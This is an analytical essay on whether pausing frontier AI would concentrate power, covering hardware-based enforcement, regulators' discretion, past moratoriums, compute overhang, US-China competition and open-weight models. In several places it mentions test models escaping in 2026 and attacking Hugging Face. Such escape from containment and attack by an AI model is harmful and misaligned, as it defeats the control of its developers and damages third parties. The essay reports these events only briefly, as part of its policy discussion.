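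Enforcing a pause would not require watching every individual, because no individual could train the most advanced AI alone as of 2026. A single training run needs a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. Satellites can photograph such buildings, and electricity companies know where they are. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Governments could track the chips from the factory onwards and inspect the few buildings that contain large numbers of them, without reading anyone's messages.

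One reader of Barnett's essay asked what would explain a world in 2230 where AI had barely advanced since 2030. The reader's first guess was strong norms against building advanced AI, along with laws and monitoring aimed at hardware and its supply chain. This would also require better ways to tell dangerous computing from harmless computing. The reader thought it would be very surprising if this turned out to be possible.

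Hardware monitoring would probably work at first, but it would get harder as algorithms improved, because training a prohibited model would take fewer chips. Suppose that training a model just above the legal limit takes 100,000 chips when the pause begins. If the requirement kept falling threefold a year, the rate Davidson and his co-authors reported, it would be about 11,000 chips after two years, 400 after five and two after ten. Inspectors who began with a handful of enormous buildings would have to check ordinary server rooms and eventually private homes. Better chips would reduce the numbers further.

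Hanson makes the same point about regulation in general. To keep the same restrictions on AI systems of a given power, regulators would have to cover more companies, countries and kinds of hardware every year, "without obvious limit". The boundary between AI and other software is also unclear. A law could describe the structure that today's most advanced models share, but developers could switch to another one. Hanson expects a regulator that started with a few AI companies to end up overseeing most software and computers, since agencies tend to expand what they regulate even when technology and public opinion stay the same.

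A rule could instead cover only the most powerful systems at any given time, and let everyone build what it had forbidden a few years before. Hanson thinks this might make sense if stronger AI systems could restrain weaker ones. But if the rule held back the most powerful systems, other developers would catch up, and regulators would again have more organisations to watch.

A commenter on Hanson's post who works in machine learning said that a coding model running on a single commercial chip now does at least as well as the best models of a year earlier. The claim covers only one kind of task, but it fits the general trend. However, developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones. During a pause, nobody would legally have a model above the limit to copy from, so progress towards the limit might be much faster than progress past it.

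People disagree about how much a pause would slow algorithmic progress. Barnett thinks this progress comes mostly from small experiments and published ideas. If so, stopping it would require a global monitoring system and police who suppressed what people normally consider free speech. According to Astral Codex Ten, a pause might slow it very slightly, because researchers would have fewer large models to work with. If large experiments matter more than that, limiting the number of chips anyone can use would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, and inspectors could enforce the pause for much longer. No pause has been tried, so this is untested.

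### Who decides what is allowed?

Quintin Pope was more concerned about the officials who would give permission than about surveillance. He imagined a panel like the committees that approve medicines and experiments on people. Anyone who wanted to adapt an AI system to a new purpose would have to argue their case before it, and it might consider whether the purpose was appropriate or how it would affect jobs. The panel could in effect veto any use it disliked, so political factions would compete to control it. It would also have a strong incentive never to accept that anybody had solved the alignment problem, since a solution would give it less reason to exist.

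Pope compared this to giving the US government control over ARPANET, the small research network that preceded the internet, including the power to stop any computer from communicating with any other. Few people would have minded at the time, because hardly anyone used the network, but a generation later that control would have been one of the most powerful tools of censorship ever created.

His solution was to limit officials to judging specific safety concerns, defined as narrowly as possible, using the most objective measurements available. A limit on computing power meets this standard well, because an inspector only has to compare a number with a threshold and has little room to favour anyone. But as algorithms improve, the same computing power produces more capable models, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold or start judging what each model can do and whether its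 safeguards are good enough. Amodei's proposal that the government should block models that pose "unacceptable" risks leaves officials with a lot to decide. So the longer a pause lasted, the harder it would be to keep out the discretion that Pope feared.

Barnett was more sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful AI and to compulsory liability insurance, provided the details were right. Both would give a government some power over companies, but neither would require the government to stop the technology everywhere.

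A government could also exempt itself. In 1946, the US Congress gave a federal commission sole ownership of the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and the government went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. An AI pause that bound companies but not the armed forces would be the worst kind of pause for anyone who fears an AI-enabled coup. Even a pause that covered the armed forces would leave them with existing models. These are much better than GPT-4, which Pope already thought good enough for policing opinions, so a government could use them to monitor its citizens on the pretext of enforcing a pause.

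Some opponents of a pause want governments to invest in resilience instead, which means helping society withstand cyberattacks and other misuse of AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes this case from the view that AI is a normal technology. It blames slow, ineffective federal policymaking for making drastic restrictions on companies look attractive. It predicts that governments that don't invest in resilience will resort to measures such as banning the spread of AI models, which would be more burdensome and less effective. But better defences against hackers wouldn't do much about a president who uses AI to replace his officials. The alternative to a pause for that danger would have to be something like the laws on military command that Davidson recommends.

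### Would governments go that far?

In a comment on Barnett's essay, Zach Stein-Perlman accepted for the sake of argument that an indefinite pause would require global totalitarianism. He still thought that a campaign for a pause would hardly make totalitarianism more likely, because people and states would almost certainly prefer to give up the pause. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives under closed autocracies, and that Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China were among the most influential countries of the last century. These examples show that totalitarian states are common, but they are weaker evidence about a totalitarian world government, which has never existed.

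The disagreement is partly about what governments would do if a pause began to fail. If inspectors kept finding secret training runs, governments could spend more on surveillance or decide that the agreement was no longer worth keeping. Another reader expected them to give up, because capable AI would spread in the countries with the weakest rules and the others would have to compete. Rivalry between great powers makes this more likely. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* gives the American and Chinese fear of falling behind each other as the standard reason to doubt that a pause could last. Barnett thought his objection should count against a pause in either case. But a pause that collapses threatens freedom much less than one that ends in a world government, so opposing a pause for fear of tyranny makes sense only if a world government is reasonably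 likely.

A pause might also become permanent without police enforcement. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that rapid progress in AI depends on huge investment, which would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. If so, AI would stay behind because few people were willing to fund it, though faster chips would still slowly lower costs. Governments would then need much less surveillance to maintain the pause. wolajacy considers this a terrible result, but society would lose technology without the state gaining power.

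Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, thinks neither kind of permanent stop is likely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put the fire out in case they can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people in the future will want it too, and she sees no reason to trust them less than us. This is a good reason to expect demand for AI to survive a pause, but whether people could act on that demand would depend on how much say they still had in government, which is what Barnett worries about.

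Short or voluntary pauses avoid most of these problems. To enforce the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, a government would have needed to check a few well-known companies. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a version that needs no government. A single leading company would stop its most advanced training, move staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause. Nobody would gain power to coerce anyone, but the company alone would set the terms of its pause, including what counts as stopping.

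But PauseAI, the best-known campaign for a pause, calls in *mitigating pause failures* for one "of indeterminate length", which would end when there was enough agreement that people knew how to build aligned AI and could do so carefully and democratically. This is close to the pause Barnett describes, which also has no end date. PauseAI answers part of his argument by proposing to stop early, while AI is still some way from being dangerous, so that imperfect enforcement and the occasional algorithmic breakthrough wouldn't be disastrous. With that safety margin, a pause could tolerate some cheating and so would need less surveillance. The margin shrinks as training gets cheaper, though, so stopping early postpones the problem of enforcement without solving it.

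### What happened in earlier moratoriums

Barnett lists some temporary bans that governments or scientists soon lifted and others that turned into law, and he doesn't claim that such bans always become permanent. Hanson makes a stronger claim in *This Time Is Always Different*. He says that no committee given the power to block a change until it seemed good has ever gone on to allow it. He says such committees have typically blocked change indefinitely, and he finds the powers needed for a global AI pause "scary huge".

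The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, is a partial counterexample. Leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone experiments that might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although no law or inspectorate enforced the pause. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them.

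It would be unwise to expect the same from AI. The biologists were a small community who relied largely on public funding, and no company or country stood to gain a decisive advantage from a few months' head start. They also had a practical way to end the moratorium because they knew how to build laboratories that contained microbes. AI developers have no equally trusted method of containment, as the escapes of 2026 showed. Still, the biologists' experience shows that a moratorium can end on time if the people who start it can say what would make it safe to resume the research.

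Germany's temporary nuclear moratorium did become permanent, as Barnett says. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government took the country's oldest reactors offline for three months. By the end of June, parliament had voted to close all of Germany's reactors by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. But many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had already planned to phase it out. The moratorium made it easier to do what much of the public already wanted. The same could be true of an AI pause, given how many people tell pollsters that they want one.

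Germany phased out nuclear power without becoming a police state. Elected politicians passed the law, and nobody needed to monitor private citizens because nuclear power stations are as hard to hide now as they were in 2011. Other countries kept building reactors without putting the German policy at risk. The case therefore supports Barnett's claim that temporary bans can last, but not his claim that lasting bans need tyranny. That second claim depends on AI becoming cheap to build and on the advantage a country would gain by breaking the rules.

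The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is more like an AI pause in that respect, because the countries that paused were military rivals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty, and the Soviet Union started again in 1961. In 1963 the three countries agreed to a permanent ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect them from a distance. They still allowed underground tests, because they couldn't agree on the intrusive inspections that banning them would have required.

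The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is the usual model for an agreement on AI. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that the writer Sebastian Mallaby recently called for an AI equivalent, and argues that the treaty's record counts against one. Five states were recognised as nuclear powers when countries ratified the treaty, and four more have acquired the bomb since, though historians generally think one of them, Israel, already had a weapon by 1970. That is still much better than people feared in the early 1960s, when President Kennedy worried there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975.

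Hanson claimed that AI regulation would "in effect require a world government", and one of his readers raised nuclear weapons as a counterexample. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited their spread without a world government. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep track of uranium and plutonium in countries that have promised not to build weapons, and have no reason to watch most people. The agency can't force a country to do anything, which fits Hanson's observation that the world has mainly allowed global regulators to scold or nudge. Someone replied to the reader that the materials for a bomb have always been far harder to get than the materials for AI. A bomb still takes kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas the number of chips needed to train a given model falls every year.

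Free Beacon credits American power more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the small number of nuclear states. Most US allies did without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them, and many South Koreans now want a bomb because they trust it less. Force has also played a part, as when Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed similar enforcement for AI in 2023, writing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This kind of enforcement requires a few countries strong enough to punish the others, though not a world government.

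The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear states only those that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Countries without nuclear weapons received help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for promising not to acquire weapons. The five nuclear states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but all of them still have nuclear weapons. The United States and China would probably lead an AI agreement on the same model, and it might let both keep systems that it denied to everyone else. That possibility matters a great deal to people who fear concentrated power.

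## Could a pause hand the advantage to those outside it, or to whoever moves first when it ends?

Besides favouring the countries that wrote its rules, a pause could produce a dominant power that nobody intended. A country that refused to stop, or that signed and carried on in secret, could overtake those that stopped. Even if everyone obeyed, computing power could build up during the pause, and the first developer to use it afterwards could gain a large lead.

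### Why some people want democracies to stay ahead

Fear of concentrated power becomes a reason to move quickly when the power people fear is a foreign government. If the United States and its allies paused and China didn't, a one-party state that already uses AI to censor speech and control ethnic minorities might end up with the most capable AI. Anthropic made this case in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. It shares Davidson's worry that AI could replace the people who enforce a ruler's orders, and it wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028.

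Amodei had already written in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), and he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. According to Semafor, he thinks democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. In *The Speed Dilemma*, the blogger sevdeawesome quotes him as saying that this makes every decision feel "balanced on the edge of a knife".

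The Trump administration puts more weight on speed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

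Belrose was doubtful about a worldwide pause in 2023 because any country could gain so much by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing secretly. Astral Codex Ten reproduces her list of expected consequences, in which developers in paused countries secretly rent chips abroad, the least cautious researchers go to work for foreign projects, and governments outside the pause invest heavily to get ahead. She expected all of these projects to care less about safety than the ones they replaced.

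Anthropic also argues that a close race is dangerous in itself, because companies hurry their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. On this view, a large lead gives democracies room to be careful and a stronger negotiating position. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about restricting chip exports but thinks this adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely. He also criticises Amodei for saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. If both governments believe that about each other, neither has a reason to stop.

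A lead of 12 to 24 months should also worry people who fear any single holder of power. If capability doubled every four months, that lead would make the leader between 8 and 64 times as capable as its follower. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, a small number of companies, all American, share that lead. Amodei accepts part of the objection, since he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. The case for a democratic lead therefore depends on the leading country remaining a democracy, which Davidson's coup scenarios put in doubt.

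### How much would an American pause give China?

In May Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. The company competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls on their chips, so its view of the race isn't neutral.

Suppose American companies lead Chinese companies by six months. If only the American companies paused and the Chinese companies kept their normal speed, a six-month pause would use up the lead. A one-year pause would put the Chinese companies six months ahead, making their AI 2.8 times as capable as the American companies' AI if capability doubled every four months.

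But China's normal speed depends partly on American progress. Anthropic describes "distillation attacks", in which Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. During an American pause, they would soon run out of better models to copy. If they then progressed at half speed, a one-year pause would leave them three months ahead instead of six.

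The ease of copying also weakens the case for racing. Every model that an American company sells gives its rivals something to learn from, and a thief who stole the trained parameters would have the whole model. Faster development doesn't produce a long lead if rivals can copy the results within months. Anthropic is trying to prevent this copying. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee for the company, said it had barred customers majority-owned by firms based in restricted regions such as China. He also called access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

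China is much further behind in chips than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry if the US government tightened its chip export restrictions. Those restrictions have had large gaps. US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The export rules didn't prevent this because they covered chip sales but not remote rentals. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals.

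If these controls hold, an American pause on training would use up the lead in models but keep the lead in chips. If a Chinese rival pulled ahead, American companies could resume training with many times its computing power and would have a good chance of catching up. This makes a pause by one country less reckless than the usual picture of a race suggests. It would work less well with a ban on new data centres, like the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed, because companies would have nowhere to install new chips.

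A secret project is harder to deal with because others must detect it before they can respond, and detection may require the kind of surveillance that worries Barnett. A delay in detecting it would also do more harm if the project had automated its research, because a few months in hiding could then give it an enormous lead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The two governments then agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S.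 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control.

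Neither government has agreed to limit training. The military promise might prevent machines from starting a war by accident, but it would do little against a coup, because a president who orders robots to clear the streets is a human involved in the decision. The talks could become more useful if they led to ways for each government to check the other's behaviour. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification methods.

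The chip controls make it safer for the United States to pause alone, but they may also make China less willing to pause with it. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule, which came out three days before the leaders met. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' concern that the new curbs would test the two countries' improved relations.

### What could build up during a pause

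Belrose's other objection applies even if every country joins. Compute overhang is computing power that builds up while a rule restricts training and that developers can use all at once when the rule ends. She pointed out that most proposals, including the 2023 open letter, would restrict training but leave chip research alone, since chips have so many other uses. If a dollar kept buying twice as much computation every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. The formula is:

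growth in computing power = 2^(length of pause / doubling time)

Ten years contain four doublings and 2⁴ is 16, while twenty years contain eight and 2⁸ is 256, so her arithmetic is correct.

Belrose feared that one or a few AI systems would suddenly become far more capable and hold immense power themselves, so she was mainly describing a loss of control. The same jump could also concentrate power in a company. Suppose two companies resume training after a ten-year pause, and one finishes a month before the other. Normally, a month's improvement in chips gives a company about 2% more computation for its money. After the pause, the first company would have a model for that month trained on 16 times as much computation as any other model in the world.

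As of 2026, nobody has paused for close to ten years. But the largest clusters of AI chips grow much faster than chips improve, because companies also buy more chips. In 2025, researchers working with Epoch found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled about every nine months since 2019. A pause that stopped only large training runs might also let algorithms keep improving about threefold a year. The table shows how much each would grow during a pause.

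| Length of pause | Chips alone, at Belrose's rate | Largest clusters | Largest clusters and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.03 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Six months | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| Two years | 1.7 times | 6.3 times | 57 times |

For comparison, outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3. A two-year pause could therefore be followed by a jump almost that large if companies kept building clusters and improving algorithms in the meantime. The jump after a six-week pause would be very small. Anthropic's delay is about that long, and since its competitors are still training, the industry as a whole won't build up unused computing power.

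These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the pause slows neither chip purchases nor research. They also describe progress that would have happened anyway, since an overhang can at most bring AI back to where it would have been without the pause. The danger is that this progress arrives suddenly, when one company may be ready for it before the others.

### Would developers catch up all at once?

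Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that a pause leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and they can then get most of the way back to where they would have been. He thinks a sudden end is plausible. A law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might drop it in alarm at progress abroad. In the last case, a rival outside the pause could set off a rush among the paused companies to use all their chips.

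He suggests raising the limit on training runs gradually. Suppose after a two-year pause the largest clusters are 6.3 times as powerful as before, and the government lets the largest permitted training run double every three months. If clusters keep doubling every nine months, the limit would take a year to catch up with them. During that year the company with the most chips couldn't use all its chips on one model, so smaller competitors would have a chance to match it. Belrose thought a gradual end would only reduce the problem, since the computing power available for training would still grow faster than usual. She also doubted that governments would keep to a careful schedule once the pause became a political fight.

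Companies might not be able to use the extra computing power well, either. Stein-Perlman points out that a developer learns from each training run how to do the next, larger one. A pause would also deprive companies of some of the revenue, investors and staff that make larger runs possible.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case in which an outside event halted a technology's progress, its main ingredient kept improving, and the technology then jumped back to its old trend. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other purposes but also produced jet engines. Once private buyers could get these engines, jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly within two years.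 The record still didn't quite return to its earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again.

Heninger, like wolajacy, expects a ban to drive investors away, and he adds that researchers would leave too and be slow to return. A ban on AI would also reduce demand for chips, whereas jet engine makers never depended on record-breaking cars for business. I find this convincing for long pauses, but less so for a pause of a few months, because companies would already have ordered their chips and could use them to serve customers in the meantime. His historical search is only weak evidence, since few technologies have stopped for outside reasons while their main ingredient kept improving.

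A reply to *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* on the forum LessWrong accepted that something like an overhang might have happened to the US navy between the world wars, but added that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. The case is still interesting because the pause came from treaties, signed in 1922 and 1930, that stopped the main naval powers from building most new battleships. Japan let the limits lapse at the end of 1936 and began building the largest battleship in history the next year. The United States then built far more ships because it had far more industry. The capacity to respond mattered more than leaving first, which is reassuring about countries that might defect from an AI pause, but less so about whoever owns the most chips.

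Another LessWrong post, *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, objects more generally that a pause's direct effect is delay and faster progress afterwards is only a side effect, so anyone who thinks the side effect is larger should have to show it. In response, one commenter argued that Nvidia would release three new generations of graphics cards during a three-year pause. If each were four times as fast as the last at running AI models, as one recent generation was, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power. But Nvidia has released a new generation about every two years, which would make the increase about eightfold. At Belrose's rate, it would be only 2.3-fold.

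The post's objection is stronger on safety than on concentrated power. A pause gives everyone extra time, but an overhang could favour the company with the most chips.

Governments could prevent an overhang by limiting chips as well as training. But those same chips would let paused companies respond to a defector. Someone who mainly fears China has a reason to let American companies keep buying chips during a pause, while someone who mainly fears those companies has a reason to stop them.

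The overhang argument has little force against a pause of a few weeks, but against a six-month pause it is a good reason to lift the restriction gradually. It is strongest for pauses of roughly two to five years, which are long enough for a lot of computing power to build up but short enough that companies might keep buying chips in the hope of using them. Belrose's figures for ten and twenty years are larger, but a chip industry that had lost AI training as a customer for that long probably wouldn't keep improving at the old rate. Even a two-year pause would last four times as long as a six-month American lead, so it would be hard to sustain without China's participation.

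## Does releasing models openly spread power, and does it rule out a pause?

Many people who fear concentrated power think that publishing AI models is a better remedy than a pause. If anyone can download and run a model, no company can take it away, and no official has to decide who may use it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Pause supporters reply that nobody can recall a published model, so each release makes a later pause harder.

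### What a download contains

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it adjusted during training, it gives up control over what people do with them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the benefits. Users can run the model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, and adapt it to a particular task. They can keep the same version for as long as they like, because no provider can change or withdraw it. Some safety research also needs direct access to weights.

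In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the open-model developer Reflection, compares using open models to owning technology instead of renting it. Owning can be much cheaper. According to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, the online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open-weight ones. Open models can also help in an emergency. OpenAI's escaped test models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j told Cybernews that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were capable enough.

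An open-weight model on a dissident's own computer has an advantage over ChatGPT, since there is no account for a company to close or the police to inspect. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* goes further and calls these models the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism, but activists have other tools.

An open-weight download leaves out most of what a user would need to make the next model. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* distinguishes open-weight models from truly open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Cybernews notes that most open-weight developers keep both secret. Someone who downloads such a model can modify it but can't reproduce it, and has to wait for the developer to release a better one.

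It doesn't include any chips either. Suppose a company with a million chips and a university with a thousand download the same model. If the chips are equally fast, the company can run a thousand times as many copies. Open release can give everyone AI workers of the same quality, but how many each person can run still depends on how many chips they can afford. The number of AI workers matters a great deal in the coup scenarios of Davidson and his co-authors.

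Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* makes a similar objection to activists who want communities to own small AI models. Somebody still has to pay for the computers, set technical standards and settle disputes about data. The essay cites Karl Marx's reply to the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that changing who owns production doesn't decentralise it if the process has to be centralised. Cosmos expects a few companies to control frontier AI whatever happens, and looks to their customers to limit their power. For example, a medical licensing body could refuse to certify clinics that use unsafe tools, and insurers could charge those clinics more. That would restrain what AI companies sell, but not models they use only internally.

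### Three arguments against restricting open models

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, set out the argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, along with licences to deploy them and perhaps to develop them.

Howard argued that a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. A government that insisted on such a guarantee would have to limit the public to a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. Staff inside the company would still have the full model and could retrain it, study its internals and use it to build its successor. If AI became extremely powerful, everyone who wanted power would try to get a full model by training one, stealing one or taking over an organisation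 that had one. Howard expected the rich and the unscrupulous to succeed. He also thought that the board issuing the licences would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Howard's argument is clever because it doesn't require anyone to doubt that AI is dangerous. If AI is an ordinary technology, he thinks licensing would be a fairly harmless mistake. If it becomes as powerful as the white paper warned it could be, licensing would do the most damage. Howard believed there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate of less than a 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043. That estimate is hard to reconcile with leading researchers' current forecasts, but his argument about power doesn't depend on it.

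Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, not how they develop it. Anyone who caused harm with a model would be liable for it. Companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some connections would need a safety audit first. He reasoned that a model can't hurt anybody until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this reasoning, because OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out. Howard could reply that testing is a use, but rules on use would then have to cover what companies do with unreleased models, and such rules would start to resemble the licensing he opposes.

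Howard also thought that governments couldn't enforce limits on computing power, because gamers around the world could connect their graphics cards and train a model together, much as volunteers already lend their computers to scientific projects. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model on machines spread over three continents, but it had 10 billion parameters, while leading open models have hundreds of billions. For now, this suggests that enforcement would get harder over time, as Barnett argued, rather than fail at once.

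Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, supported much the same policy but was far less worried. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity, arguing that AI is code that people own and control. He wanted large companies, start-ups and open-source developers to be free to build AI as fast as they could. He wasn't afraid that the owners of AI would keep its benefits to themselves, because he thought they would make the most money by selling it to as many customers as possible. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October, he argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. He also praised leading figures in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that treats faster technological growth as a good in itself.

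The argument about customers explains why companies sell AI services, but it doesn't explain why a company would sell its best model if the model were worth more in-house. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public in 2026, although it had safety reasons. Accelerationism doesn't require openness either, since someone who cares only about speed could accept a single closed company in the lead if it moved quickly. Andreessen avoids that conclusion because he also believes in competition. He had a financial interest too, since his firm backed start-ups and he sat on the board of Meta, which was giving away its Llama models.

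Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the search company Perplexity, holds views much closer to those of the people he criticises. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. He objects that a few private companies are deciding, in the name of safety, who may do frontier research.

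Konwinski's example is a 2026 Anthropic policy that let the company secretly worsen some of its model's answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems with it. Researchers objected and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Anthropic has a real grievance about rivals who copy its models, and any business may refuse to help a competitor. But a researcher whom Anthropic openly refused could go elsewhere, while one who unknowingly got worse answers might publish wrong results or abandon a good idea. Nobody can secretly worsen the answers of an open model that a person runs on their own machine.

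Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons, an organisation that would bring together scientists from many institutions and give them frontier-scale computing power. He admits it couldn't match the budgets of the largest companies, but he thinks scarcity might push researchers towards methods the companies overlook. His precedent is the early internet, where researchers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept the basic protocols open although telephone and computer companies had strong incentives to close them. The internet was easier to keep open in one respect, because a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while a frontier model costs billions to train.

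These three differ more about danger than about openness. Andreessen thinks the danger of extinction is imaginary, Howard thinks it is uncertain and easy to make worse, and Konwinski takes it seriously. Andreessen wants no barriers to open source, and Howard would regulate how AI is used. Konwinski writes about what to build and doesn't say what he would forbid. A pause on frontier training would conflict with Andreessen's and Howard's positions, but it would conflict with Konwinski's only if it also stopped the commons from catching up.

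### How far behind are open models?

Open models can't do much to balance a company whose own models are far better. Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

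"Clearly better" has a statistical meaning here. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Because that score is somewhat uncertain, the researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results. They used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of these comparisons. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

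The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve results on public ones, and that closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that some outside providers may run open models badly, which would make the gap look bigger than it is.

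AISI tested only hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Open models had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap was closing, but AISI warned that they might not match the large jump that closed models made in April. By October the gap in cyber ability was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier.

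The table converts these lags into ratios with the formula used for the leading companies.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag | Closed leader's advantage if capability doubles every year | Closed leader's advantage if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| Epoch AI, stricter test | General | 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
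| CAISI | General | About 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | 1.3 to 1.5 times | 2 to 3.4 times |
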